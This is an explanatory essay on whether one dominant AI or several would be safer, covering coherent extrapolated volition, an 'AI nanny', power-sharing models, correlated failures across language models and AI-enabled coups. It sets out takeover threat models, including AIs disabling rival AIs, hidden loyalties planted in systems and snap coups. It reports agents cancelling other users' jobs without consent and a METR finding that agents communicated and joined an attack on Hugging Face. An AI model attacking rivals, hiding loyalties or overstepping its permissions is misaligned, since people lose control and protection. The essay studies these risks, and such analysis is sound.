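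Bostrom's forecast is easier to accept because he defines a singleton broadly. The world would also form one if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values. Readers can therefore infer little from the forecast about how likely it is that one AI will rule.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

If an AI did gain that much power, somebody would have to decide how it should use that power. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his decision, but he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this better-informed choice Fred's volition.

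Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence should predict, or "extrapolate", the volition of all humanity, meaning what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article that sets out his views, gives an example. Nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone.

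A strong, settled preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%, so agreement here is not a majority vote. Preventing something would require less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should ask its programmers for help or shut down safely.

Yudkowsky intended this procedure only as a starting point. The AI would first find out what people wanted to replace it with, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. He wanted to keep programmers from making their own values permanent. He also hoped groups with opposing values could agree on the procedure and would have less reason to fight over the first superintelligence.

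The proposal has trouble with a selfish majority. Yudkowsky imagines that 80% of people, even after extrapolation, might vote to let anyone create artificial minds and torture them. He refuses to rule this out with a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values. But he would allow a "Last Judge", one person who inspects the predicted outcome and approves or rejects it. The Arbital article suggests using the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to veto everyone else's. That could prevent such an outcome, but it would also give the contributors some of the special power that the proposal was meant to deny them.

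The rule for combining wishes could also give a small minority control. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one bargaining method, in which a random person becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven worth +1 to everyone else, and 1% would create a hell worth −100. If negotiations fail, the expected value for the majority is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01. The majority would be better off with a future worth nothing, so the 1% could demand all the resources in return for doing no harm.

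Nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation, and the Arbital article describes it as too complicated for a first superhuman AI. It recommends that the first such AI do a limited task and that the project try coherent extrapolated volition later. This plan could fail if the first system to get far enough ahead became dominant, because its controllers would then have to give up power voluntarily.

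### Goertzel's AI nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought Yudkowsky's plan depended on breakthroughs nobody knew how to make. He proposed a more limited and temporary ruler in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) and in a 2012 journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. He uses "Singularity" to mean the arrival of vastly superhuman intelligence, after which the future is very hard to predict.

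The nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its fixed goals would include reducing disease and scarcity, preventing technologies that threatened its work, and avoiding actions that a strong majority would oppose. It would be strongly inhibited from changing these goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. Within 200 years, it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI, and people would use that time to work out how to make that AI safe.

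Goertzel argues that people can't stop technology from advancing, that mass destruction will take less and less skill, and that human institutions won't be able to keep watch. He thinks permanent restrictions would be undesirable and that an AI nanny would be much easier to build than a safe, self-improving superintelligence.

This last claim is the most doubtful. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel's design avoids one of them, since the nanny doesn't have to keep its goals intact while redesigning itself. But it would still need the right goals and would have to interpret them correctly for two centuries. Goertzel includes a goal of listening to people who think it has misunderstood, but admits that it might misunderstand that goal too. He answers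 only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody notices a fatal flaw after the launch.

The nanny would also have to police an open-ended world while barely improving itself. Goertzel compares the task to supervising a room full of chimpanzees. That comparison fails if people use other AIs to invent things the nanny can't recognise as dangerous. The nanny could ban those AIs, but that would hold back much of the research that was supposed to produce its successor.

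Goertzel accepts that either one party would have to impose the nanny on everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today. Imposing it carries the dangers Bostrom described. If governments could cooperate well enough to build a nanny, they might also be able to control dangerous technology without one, although keeping an agreement going for decades could be harder than reaching it.

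### From coordination to one ruling AI

The coordination argument shows a need for coordination, but it doesn't establish that an AI should provide it. A democratic world republic would also fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton, and its citizens could pursue different aims and elect the people who decide its policies. The definition also includes a moral code whose followers give each other preferential treatment. In the two-state example, the code would work if followers refused to trade with any state that armed, and that state lost more than 1 point as a result. Once enough states followed the code, the rest would join out of self-interest, but the same mechanism could spread a bad code just as effectively.

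Competition might be controllable even without a world government. Assadi gives two alternatives: strong agreements among independent parties, and technology that makes defence so much easier than attack that a community can safely ignore its competitors. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied one such agreement in Alanya, Turkey, where fishers prevented overfishing by limiting licences and enforcing the rules themselves. They drew lots for fishing spots and rotated through them daily. States have also succeeded in limiting CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

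It would be unwise to count on a world government, strong agreements or a strong defensive advantage. If each had a 50% chance of failing to appear, given that the ones before it had failed, the chance of having none of them would be 12.5%. Assadi argues that without any of them, competition would be very likely to decide the future.

Agreements between states are also harder to enforce than fishing rules. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger one would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving it 60% of the disputed territory, but the extra territory might make it strong enough to demand the rest. Assadi discusses a proposal that states leave large deposits with a third party and lose them if they break an agreement. In the two-state example, a deposit worth more than 1 point would be enough if the third party were trustworthy and could detect violations.

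AI could help here by negotiating, checking compliance or enforcing terms. Assadi mentions "treaty bots", which rivals would build together to enforce their agreements, but warns that one side might sabotage them. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to hide a flaw in software for inspecting nuclear weapons. The winning program looked harmless but could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

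A treaty bot would enforce rules that people had written. Bostrom similarly imagines a superintelligence that guarantees security and otherwise stays almost unnoticed. Supporters of an AI that also decides the rules would have to show that human institutions would be too slow or unreliable, and that the AI would govern people better than they could govern themselves. The rapid progress of AI gives some support to the claim that institutions would be too slow. Whether an AI would govern better depends on people working out how to give it the right goals. Supporters of a single such AI would also have to show that several would not be safer.

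### Whose values, and how many people's

Coherent extrapolated volition gives every living person equal weight. The Arbital article defends this as a simple rule that rival groups could agree on, because it includes everyone who could object. Animals, the dead and future generations would count only as far as living people cared about them after extrapolation. A commenter on the article replied that the rule isn't an obvious compromise. A rich person might prefer to weight people by their present influence, and someone with many children might want to include future generations. Equal weighting would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needed.

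Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligence, published *The value of moral diversity* in April 2026. The essay examines how many people should share power. Its models suggest that between 10,000 and 1 million would be best, if they differed as much as randomly chosen people do.

One model, which the essay credits to the philosopher William MacAskill, divides the people in power into three groups. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with flourishing lives. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. "Easygoers" care mostly about nearby space and leave the rest to the other two. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future has B/(B + R) of its possible value. A single ruler would probably be an easygoer, and distant space would go to waste. A larger group is more likely to include a bodhisattva who can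 buy or trade for that space.

Another version adds "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value to zero. The table below applies the model, assuming that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The last column also assumes that one in 100,000 is a destroyer.

| People in power | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
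| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| 10,000 | 43.2% | 39.1% |
| 100,000 | 50.0% | 18.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.0% | 0.002% |

Without destroyers, the value levels off at 50% because bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common, but with destroyers it peaks at about 15,000 people and then collapses. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could destroy so much, so it gives this danger less weight than the benefits of diversity.

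The essay also considers goods that everybody values slightly but nobody would pay for alone. If each person values a dollar spent on a shared good a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on a private project, a deal in which everyone contributes becomes worthwhile once 1,000 people take part. Sharing power could also improve people's judgment, because a lone dictator may hear only from flatterers, whereas equals can argue back. Forethought expects most of that benefit to come from the first ten to a hundred people who share power.

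The models' results depend heavily on numbers that are mostly guesses, such as Forethought's estimate that anywhere from one person in four to one in a million is a bodhisattva. Members of a laboratory or government that seized power would be much more alike than randomly chosen people, so a hundred of them might provide little more diversity than one. Overall, Forethought guesses that the best number of people is higher than the models imply, partly because the models leave out fairness and the kind of people who tend to seize power.

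Forethought's argument depends on how many people hold power, not on how many governments or AI systems there are. A world republic with billions of voters would be a singleton with far more than a million people in power, while ten rival AIs that each obeyed one person would leave only ten people in power. A single authority might even make large deals over shared goods easier, and it could also stop a destroyer. The argument is therefore a reason to oppose rule by a dictator or a small group, but it doesn't rule out a singleton that many different people control.

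## One system or several: the dispute over which is safer

Whether few or many people share power, they could do so through one superintelligent AI system or several. Some writers think several systems would be safer because they could restrain one another. Others expect them to race, fight or gradually abandon human values.

### The case for several systems

In a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity would have better odds with many systems. Even if most of them were hostile, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

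This argument assumes that the aligned tenth could protect people from the other nine tenths, and that each system's values are independent of the others'. If each of 20 independent systems has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 88%. If similar training gave all 20 the same values, that chance would be 10%, the same as with a single system.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several systems to one. They acknowledge that people could become casualties of a long war between AIs, and that a one-time gamble on a single system might be safer if such wars were likely.

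### When one system could eliminate its rivals

The paper also models which outcome is more likely. Two power-seeking AGIs each go through a "takeoff", which ends when the system is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disempowers a rival unless the rival has already completed its defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use four lengths of time:

- **TT:** how long a takeoff lasts.
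- **LT:** how far the second takeoff lags behind the first.
- **AT:** how long an attack takes to plan and carry out.
- **DT:** how long a defence takes.

Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the leader can strike at TT + AT, and the follower's defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so a single system wins if

AT < LT + DT.

Suppose the leader is 60 days ahead, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. The leader strikes 6 days after its takeoff ends, but the follower's defence is not ready until day 63. If the lead is only 15 days and an attack takes 30, the defence is ready on day 18, 12 days before the attack.

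Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect the attacker to have the advantage. When both sides spend little, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, while the defender has to find most of them. In one illustration, the lag is probably months, attacks and defences take days, and the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several systems, but their simplest model suggests that one is more likely.

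A longer version lets the leader decide whether to attack. Suppose it values victory at 10, peace at 5 and a failed attack at 4. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in six. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −10, the chance must exceed three in four. The paper therefore recommends making failed attacks worse for the attacker. It also recommends keeping each system unsure whether it is ahead, because a system that is actually behind may be destroyed while it prepares to strike.

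Additional rivals also discourage an attack. If an attack had an independent 92% chance of success against each rival, the chance of defeating all of them would be 72% with four rivals and 43% with ten. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't conclude that the world needs more AGI projects, because more projects would make it harder for humanity to avoid building power-seeking AGI at all.

The model has only one round and rules out bargaining, since the leader could take a concession and attack anyway. It also assumes that the follower can't prepare a defence until its own takeoff is over. People could start preparing much earlier by using ordinary AI to find and repair security flaws, which the paper supports.

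### Competition that wears away human values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge compares the same two futures in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), one with a single AI in control and the other with many AIs of roughly equal power.

The usual objection to having many AIs, which Millidge himself has raised, is that nobody can ensure they are all aligned and that competition could undo alignment where it exists. An AI that uses some of its resources to help people has less left for its own growth. Suppose helpful AIs grow by 9% a year and selfish ones by 10%, and each group starts with half of all resources. After 500 years, the helpful group has about 1% of the total. That is still far more than it started with, so people need not become poorer, but the helpful AIs could no longer protect them from the selfish ones.

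Values could also change without any such pressure. AIs that keep learning from each other may revise their opinions, and Millidge argues that almost any random change would move them further from human values. Open-ended systems would be particularly prone to this drift because they never stop learning. A single dominant system could drift too, though no competitor would push it in a particular direction.

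Another common objection to a world with many AIs is that they could have the arms races that Bostrom wants a singleton to prevent. But Millidge thinks the race to *build* AGI is most dangerous when developers expect a single winner, because coming second would then mean losing everything, which gives each developer a reason to cut corners on safety. If several AIs are going to coexist, a developer that finishes a few months late loses only some market share.

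Millidge thinks the main advantage of having many AIs is the chance to learn from mistakes. Researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without first seeing it or its predecessors, but a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked reasonably well. A dominant system would allow only one attempt. Several attempts help only if people survive the failed ones, however. Millidge thinks they could, much as societies contain their criminals, provided that defence is at least about as easy as attack and enough of the other AIs are aligned.

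Millidge leans weakly towards expecting several AIs. A leader that could beat any one rival might still lose to a coalition, as often happens in multiplayer strategy games. He thinks a lead of a few months would probably be too short to gain a decisive advantage through politics or business. A cyberattack on rival laboratories would be faster. Defenders generally seem to have the advantage in cyberattacks, though he suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustration suggests that a single AI would dominate, largely because the attacks in it take days, which would leave little time to form a coalition. Neither side has good evidence about how long an attack would take.

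A stable balance between AIs would not necessarily be good for people. Millidge suggests that the AIs might agree to divide the universe according to their relative power, and people could then get very little unless some of the AIs represented them. He also points out that defenses against a misaligned AI make it harder for an aligned AI to stop misaligned rivals. Better computer security therefore makes a world with several AIs more likely, whether or not that world is safer. He does not settle which future would be better.

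### Five systems with a 10% chance of failure

Whether several systems are safer than one depends on whether the working systems can contain those that fail. Suppose one dominant system has a 10% chance of failing in a way that could cause a catastrophe, and the alternative is five systems that each have the same 10% chance and fail independently. If a single working system can contain the failures of the others, a catastrophe requires all five to fail, and the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If one failure is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

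Failures may also have a common cause, such as a flaw in a training method that every developer uses. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a formula for this. With probability π, something makes all *m* systems fail together. Otherwise, each fails independently with probability α. The chance that they all fail is

π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

If π is 5% and α is about 5.3%, each system still has a 10% chance of failing overall, but half of that risk is shared. The table gives the results for different numbers of failures.

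| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Independent | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 41% | 27.5% | 10% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 7.4% | 10% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% | 10% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, a single system is safer than several unless all the risk is shared. If the world can survive any one failure, five systems are slightly safer than one, and if it can survive more, they are much safer. But if the probability of a shared failure, π, is 5%, adding systems cannot bring the risk below 5%. When one failure is enough, however, sharing reduces the risk of having several systems, because they tend to fail together instead of on separate occasions.

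The example leaves out any effect the systems have on each other. Competition could raise each system's chance of failing above 10%, while learning from earlier failures could lower it.

### How often different models fail together

Nobody can test whether superintelligences fail independently, but researchers have tested today's language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models tested on 12,032 questions with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

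Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models can choose the same wrong answer without reasoning alike. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. If so, better models from rival companies could provide less independent protection.

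The chance that every model fails is more relevant to the five-system example than agreement between pairs. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong, over twice the rate a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen also proves that those correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails, so researchers have to measure that rate directly.

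For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen asked 79 such questions without the answer options, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. Options let a model guess correctly by luck, and in a large group at least one model is likely to do so. Controlling an unfamiliar AI is more like answering a question without options.

Even when one of several systems is right, people have to know which one. On a set of legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time. A majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If five AIs disagreed about a danger, people might not know which one to believe, and the majority could be wrong.

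Using models from different developers does little to guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question had correlations of about 0.65 on robust measures, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews research on software in which combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The improvement depended heavily on which models the researchers combined.

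Choosing a diverse group of models can help a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models wrote by testing how well pairs of their responses compressed together. They then scored every possible group of five models. By majority vote, the most diverse groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. This improvement is useful but far smaller than the thousandfold reductions that independence produces in the table.

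Different models also give similar responses to tasks that have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. Responses from different models averaged between 71% and 82% on a scale of similarity in meaning. Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request will naturally look alike. They found that 20–32% of paired answers expressing different ideas scored above 80% for similarity on the same scale. The original pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But neither team compared the models with people answering the same requests, and Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied responses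 just by changing the prompt. The similarity between answers is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than the shared wrong answers.

These experiments all measure answers, but the dispute is about systems that might act against people. Misaligned goals could be more independent across systems than factual errors are, or less independent if developers copy each other's training methods. The results still make it unsafe to assume that systems from five companies would provide five independent chances of success. Copies of one developer's agents provide even less assurance. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with each other in July 2026, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

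### When separate agents share a resource

Agents can get in each other's way even if none of them makes a mistake. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had nine agents choose between a server that could complete six jobs and another that could complete two, so a good split would complete eight. When agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 knew that the larger server could recover from a failure and saw evidence that it had, all nine chose it in all 24 trials. Each time, three jobs failed while the smaller server stood idle. Agents running two other models spread out and completed more jobs when each was given a different, unexplained number.

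*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether one agent serving everyone would do better than a separate agent for each user. The experiments used five models and 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. The users wanted different things, but useful compromises were possible. In most comparisons, the separate agents could message each other.

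The single coordinator did better overall in every setting. On the computing budget, separate agents running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, or 7% without messages, while the coordinator achieved 64%. In group orders and bookings, the coordinator fulfilled one user's specific request about twice as often as the separate agents.

Some of the causes were mundane. In the group orders, a user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for the agent to read it before ordering. On the computing budget, agents in larger teams often did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also openly interfered, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Opus 5 agents never did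 this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good total can hide that some users lost out to others.

These results support the claim that central coordination can prevent waste, but they provide little evidence about whether one superintelligence would be safer. The coordinator received every user's request, and the researchers scored it on how well it served the group. They did not test the main objection to a dominant system, which is that it might have harmful aims and nobody could replace it. The separate agents shared only small resources and could not permanently disable one another. More capable systems might read their messages in time and reach better compromises, or might interfere with each other more effectively.

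The gap also closed in some settings without a single agent taking over. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, act on relevant information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. These rules raised the success rate of the separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that the coordinator achieved without them. For group orders, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed succeeded when software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Common rules can therefore replace some of what a coordinator does. But the researchers could impose those rules on every agent, whereas rival developers or governments would have to agree on and enforce them.

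## How the controllers of a leading AI system could seize power

In the experiments on shared resources, researchers could impose a rule on every agent at once. Whoever controls a leading AI system has the same power over all its copies. The system could be dangerous even if it had no harmful aims of its own, because it might obey someone who did.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country. They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and warn that established democracies are also at risk.

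### Why a coup has needed many people

Nobody can arrest a parliament alone, because soldiers have to surround the building, officers have to pass on orders, and officials have to keep the ministries running afterwards. Any of them can refuse, delay or warn somebody. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law, and the troops withdrew.

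Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 take part is 12%, and with 100 commanders it falls to 0.003%. Real officers don't decide independently, since many wait to see which side is winning. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain, and some coups have succeeded with only a small part of the army, though they still needed the other units to stand aside.

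Copies of one AI system would behave much more alike than human soldiers would. If there is a 90% chance that the system will obey an illegal order, there is roughly a 90% chance that all its copies will, whether there are 20 or 20 million. This uniformity could also protect a country, because if the system reliably refused such orders, all its copies would refuse them. The outcome would depend on how developers had trained the system and who could change that training.

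### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

The most visible danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. A president could replace soldiers with robots and have them put presidential orders above court rulings. If generals objected, the president could argue that a rival country was automating its army faster. In the civil service, AI could monitor opponents and single them out for tax audits, with no officials involved who might leak the plan. Strikes would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' work.

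A hidden loyalty is harder to notice. Davidson and colleagues compare an AI with such a loyalty to a human spy, because it appears to serve an institution while advancing one person's interests. For example, an army might buy an AI system that passed every test but would side with the supplier's chief executive in a crisis. Leaders of AI projects are especially well placed to build in such a loyalty if AI has replaced the employees who would have noticed. Automating research therefore removes possible witnesses as well as speeding up progress. An AI that helps to build its successors could also pass the loyalty on to them.

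The third danger is that a few people keep the strongest capabilities to themselves. A company's leaders might restrict a new model to five colleagues, citing security. Those five could then have millions of copies working on political strategy, propaganda, new weapons or ways around constitutional limits. The AI might also help them build an army or hack into an existing army's machines, so they would not need to command one at the start.

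Each of these dangers can lead to another. Executives with exclusive access could create systems with hidden loyalties, and an army could then deploy them. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence quickly subverts the existing political and military authorities. They point out that an engineer or a foreign hacker could take control this way, not just the official leader. A plotter who seized power and replaced soldiers and officials with AI might then lose that power, because few people would be left to stop the AI from taking over.

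### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers forbid their systems to help with coups, in the documents that set out how a model should behave and in contracts with governments. Independent teams should test whether the models follow these rules and examine the models, the training data and the training code for hidden loyalties. Security measures should apply to senior executives too, so that no single person can run an unrestricted version.

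Developers would prevent exclusive access by sharing their strongest capabilities with several independent institutions and disclosing how they use their computing power. However, each additional user might misuse the capabilities or let someone steal them. Sharing only with a legislature, a court and a few outside laboratories would limit that risk better than a public release, while still giving others a way to detect and resist a plot to seize power.

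The paper recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that nobody commands enough of it to stage a coup. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's robots and one company's systems had a hidden loyalty, the other two thirds of the robots could still resist. This protection would be weaker if all three companies had built on the same model. The paper also recommends that legislatures have their own technical experts, since a plot may begin in the executive branch.

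Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could dismantle many of these safeguards while seizing power. But that would take time and could alert others. Agreement on safeguards should also be easier to reach before anyone knows who will have the strongest AI, because most leaders would rather that nobody could stage such a coup than risk a rival doing so.

### From an AI lead to a decisive strategic advantage

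A group that took over one country would still face all the others. Amadori and colleagues surveyed expert views and use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state or company to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower the rest. The argument has four steps:

1. AI takes over most AI research, so progress no longer depends on the speed of human researchers.
2. The leader's advantage grows until nobody can catch up.
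3. The leader uses its AI to develop and operate new military technology, such as drone swarms, missile defences and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate.
4. The leader disarms its rivals, or threatens to, and shuts down their AI programmes.

Amadori and colleagues base the second step on exponential progress, but a relative lead widens only if growth speeds up or the follower falls further behind. The doctrine also assumes that people can control a superintelligence. Many who doubt this accept the rest of the argument but expect the AI to end up in charge instead of its makers.

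Nuclear weapons are an obstacle to the fourth step. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a state has a decisive advantage only if it can reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level. Suppose a rival could still launch 300 warheads after a surprise attack, and the attacker's defences had an independent 99% chance of stopping each one. On average, three would get through, and the chance of stopping all 300 would be only 5%. Even if the defences stopped 99.9%, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one warhead got through. A cyberattack on the rival's command system might stop many launches at once, but if it failed, many warheads might get through together. The attacker would also have to act without ever having fully rehearsed its plan.

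Turning a good design into a working defence system also takes time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that new power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, not counting permit delays. In one of its examples, automated factories take two years to copy themselves and three quarters of them build more factories, so capacity grows 1.75-fold every two years. At that rate, a country that started with a quarter of the world's industrial capacity would need about four years to match the rest of the world, even if the rest did not grow. That would give rivals plenty of time to notice and respond.

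But the delay could be much shorter. The paper also describes a hypothetical robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year. It would pay for itself in under six months, even after $25,000 a year in running costs. If industrial capacity doubled every six months, the same country would match the rest of the world in under ten months. An attack that relied on software or very small drones might need little new industry. Slow construction is therefore a better argument against a sudden global takeover than against one that takes several years.

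### Preventive war and promises of restraint

Rivals that expected the leader to gain a decisive advantage might attack before it did. A highly effective missile defence is particularly provocative, because a state that had one could strike first without fearing retaliation. Patell and Guest stress that foreign governments could start a war over this danger even if they were mistaken about what AI could do. They note that experts disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

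Keeping the AI in a private company might not reassure other governments. After AlphaGo's success, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. In 2025 the US government awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which made it harder to separate the companies from the state.

The United States could promise not to use its AI to threaten the survival of other states. Patell and Guest call this strategy "restraint" and explain why rivals might not believe the promise. Suppose a leading state gets 5 points from leaving its rivals alone, and an aggressive government would get 10 from crushing them. A preventive war would leave a peaceful or an aggressive government with 0. After giving up 3 points to make a gesture of goodwill, a peaceful government would have 2 and an aggressive one 7. Both prefer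 that to war, so rivals can't tell from the gesture which kind of government made it.

A deposit like the one proposed to enforce treaties would work better, but here it would have to be worth more than 5 points to make even an aggressive government keep its word. The gains from world domination could be so large that hardly any deposit would be big enough. The government could also change after making the promise, through an election or because its leaders became more ambitious as their power grew.

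The state could instead train its AI systems to refuse to help with such an attack. Rivals would have to verify that the systems they knew about could not help, and that no secret ones existed. The restriction would also have to cover any successors and other technologies that the AI helped create. Developers don't know how to guarantee any of this, which is one reason some people propose joint control of the AI instead.

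Even imperfect promises can reduce the risk of war. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then obtain it, and a 40% chance that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. The rival's estimated chance of being destroyed this way is 10%. If promises lowered the 40% to 20%, that chance would fall to 5%, which might be low enough for the rival to see nuclear war as the greater risk.

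### How long such rule could last

A coup might be reversible, but some people worry that AI would let the winners rule indefinitely, which researchers call lock-in. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, along with human extinction, because humanity could never recover from either.

Dictatorships have ended when supporters deserted, citizens revolted, foreign states intervened or a leader died without an agreed successor. AI could help protect a regime against all of these. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI-assisted surveillance and lie detection could identify dissenters, and a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with new copies of one loyal model. Those copies could also enforce a succession plan after the ruler's death. If the regime controlled the whole world, no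 foreign state could intervene.

A lower risk of losing power would make a regime last far longer, as the table shows for three constant annual risks.

| Annual chance of losing power | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A regime with a constant annual risk of losing power, however small, will eventually fall. It could last forever only if that risk kept falling towards zero, so "indefinitely" is a much stronger claim than "for a thousand years". A thousand-year regime would still be a disaster for everyone who lived under it.

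The regime would also have to choose how much its AI could learn. Frozen copies, which no longer learned, would keep the same loyalty but might fail to recognize new inventions or new kinds of resistance. A system that kept learning could respond to these, but its values might drift. The regime could have a frozen model approve each change to the learning one, but the frozen model might approve changes it couldn't properly evaluate. Open-ended learning could help a group gain power but later make its rule less stable. If the regime had no competitors left, it could avoid much of this problem by suppressing invention everywhere.

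The same technology can also protect people. Surveillance could help expose a coup plot, and AI could bind states to treaties that protect their independence. Such commitments would also create a form of lock-in, and the parties might later regret terms they could no longer change.

### Outside checks at the end of 2026

Companies already have models that the public can't use. OpenAI's proof about four-dimensional spheres came from an internal model, and METR's assessment of Anthropic covered unreleased ones. The companies generally decide who can use these models and when to release them, so outsiders depend largely on the access the companies grant.

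Anthropic currently gives one outside group, METR, unusually deep access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some evidence about its models because criminals or competitors could use it, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

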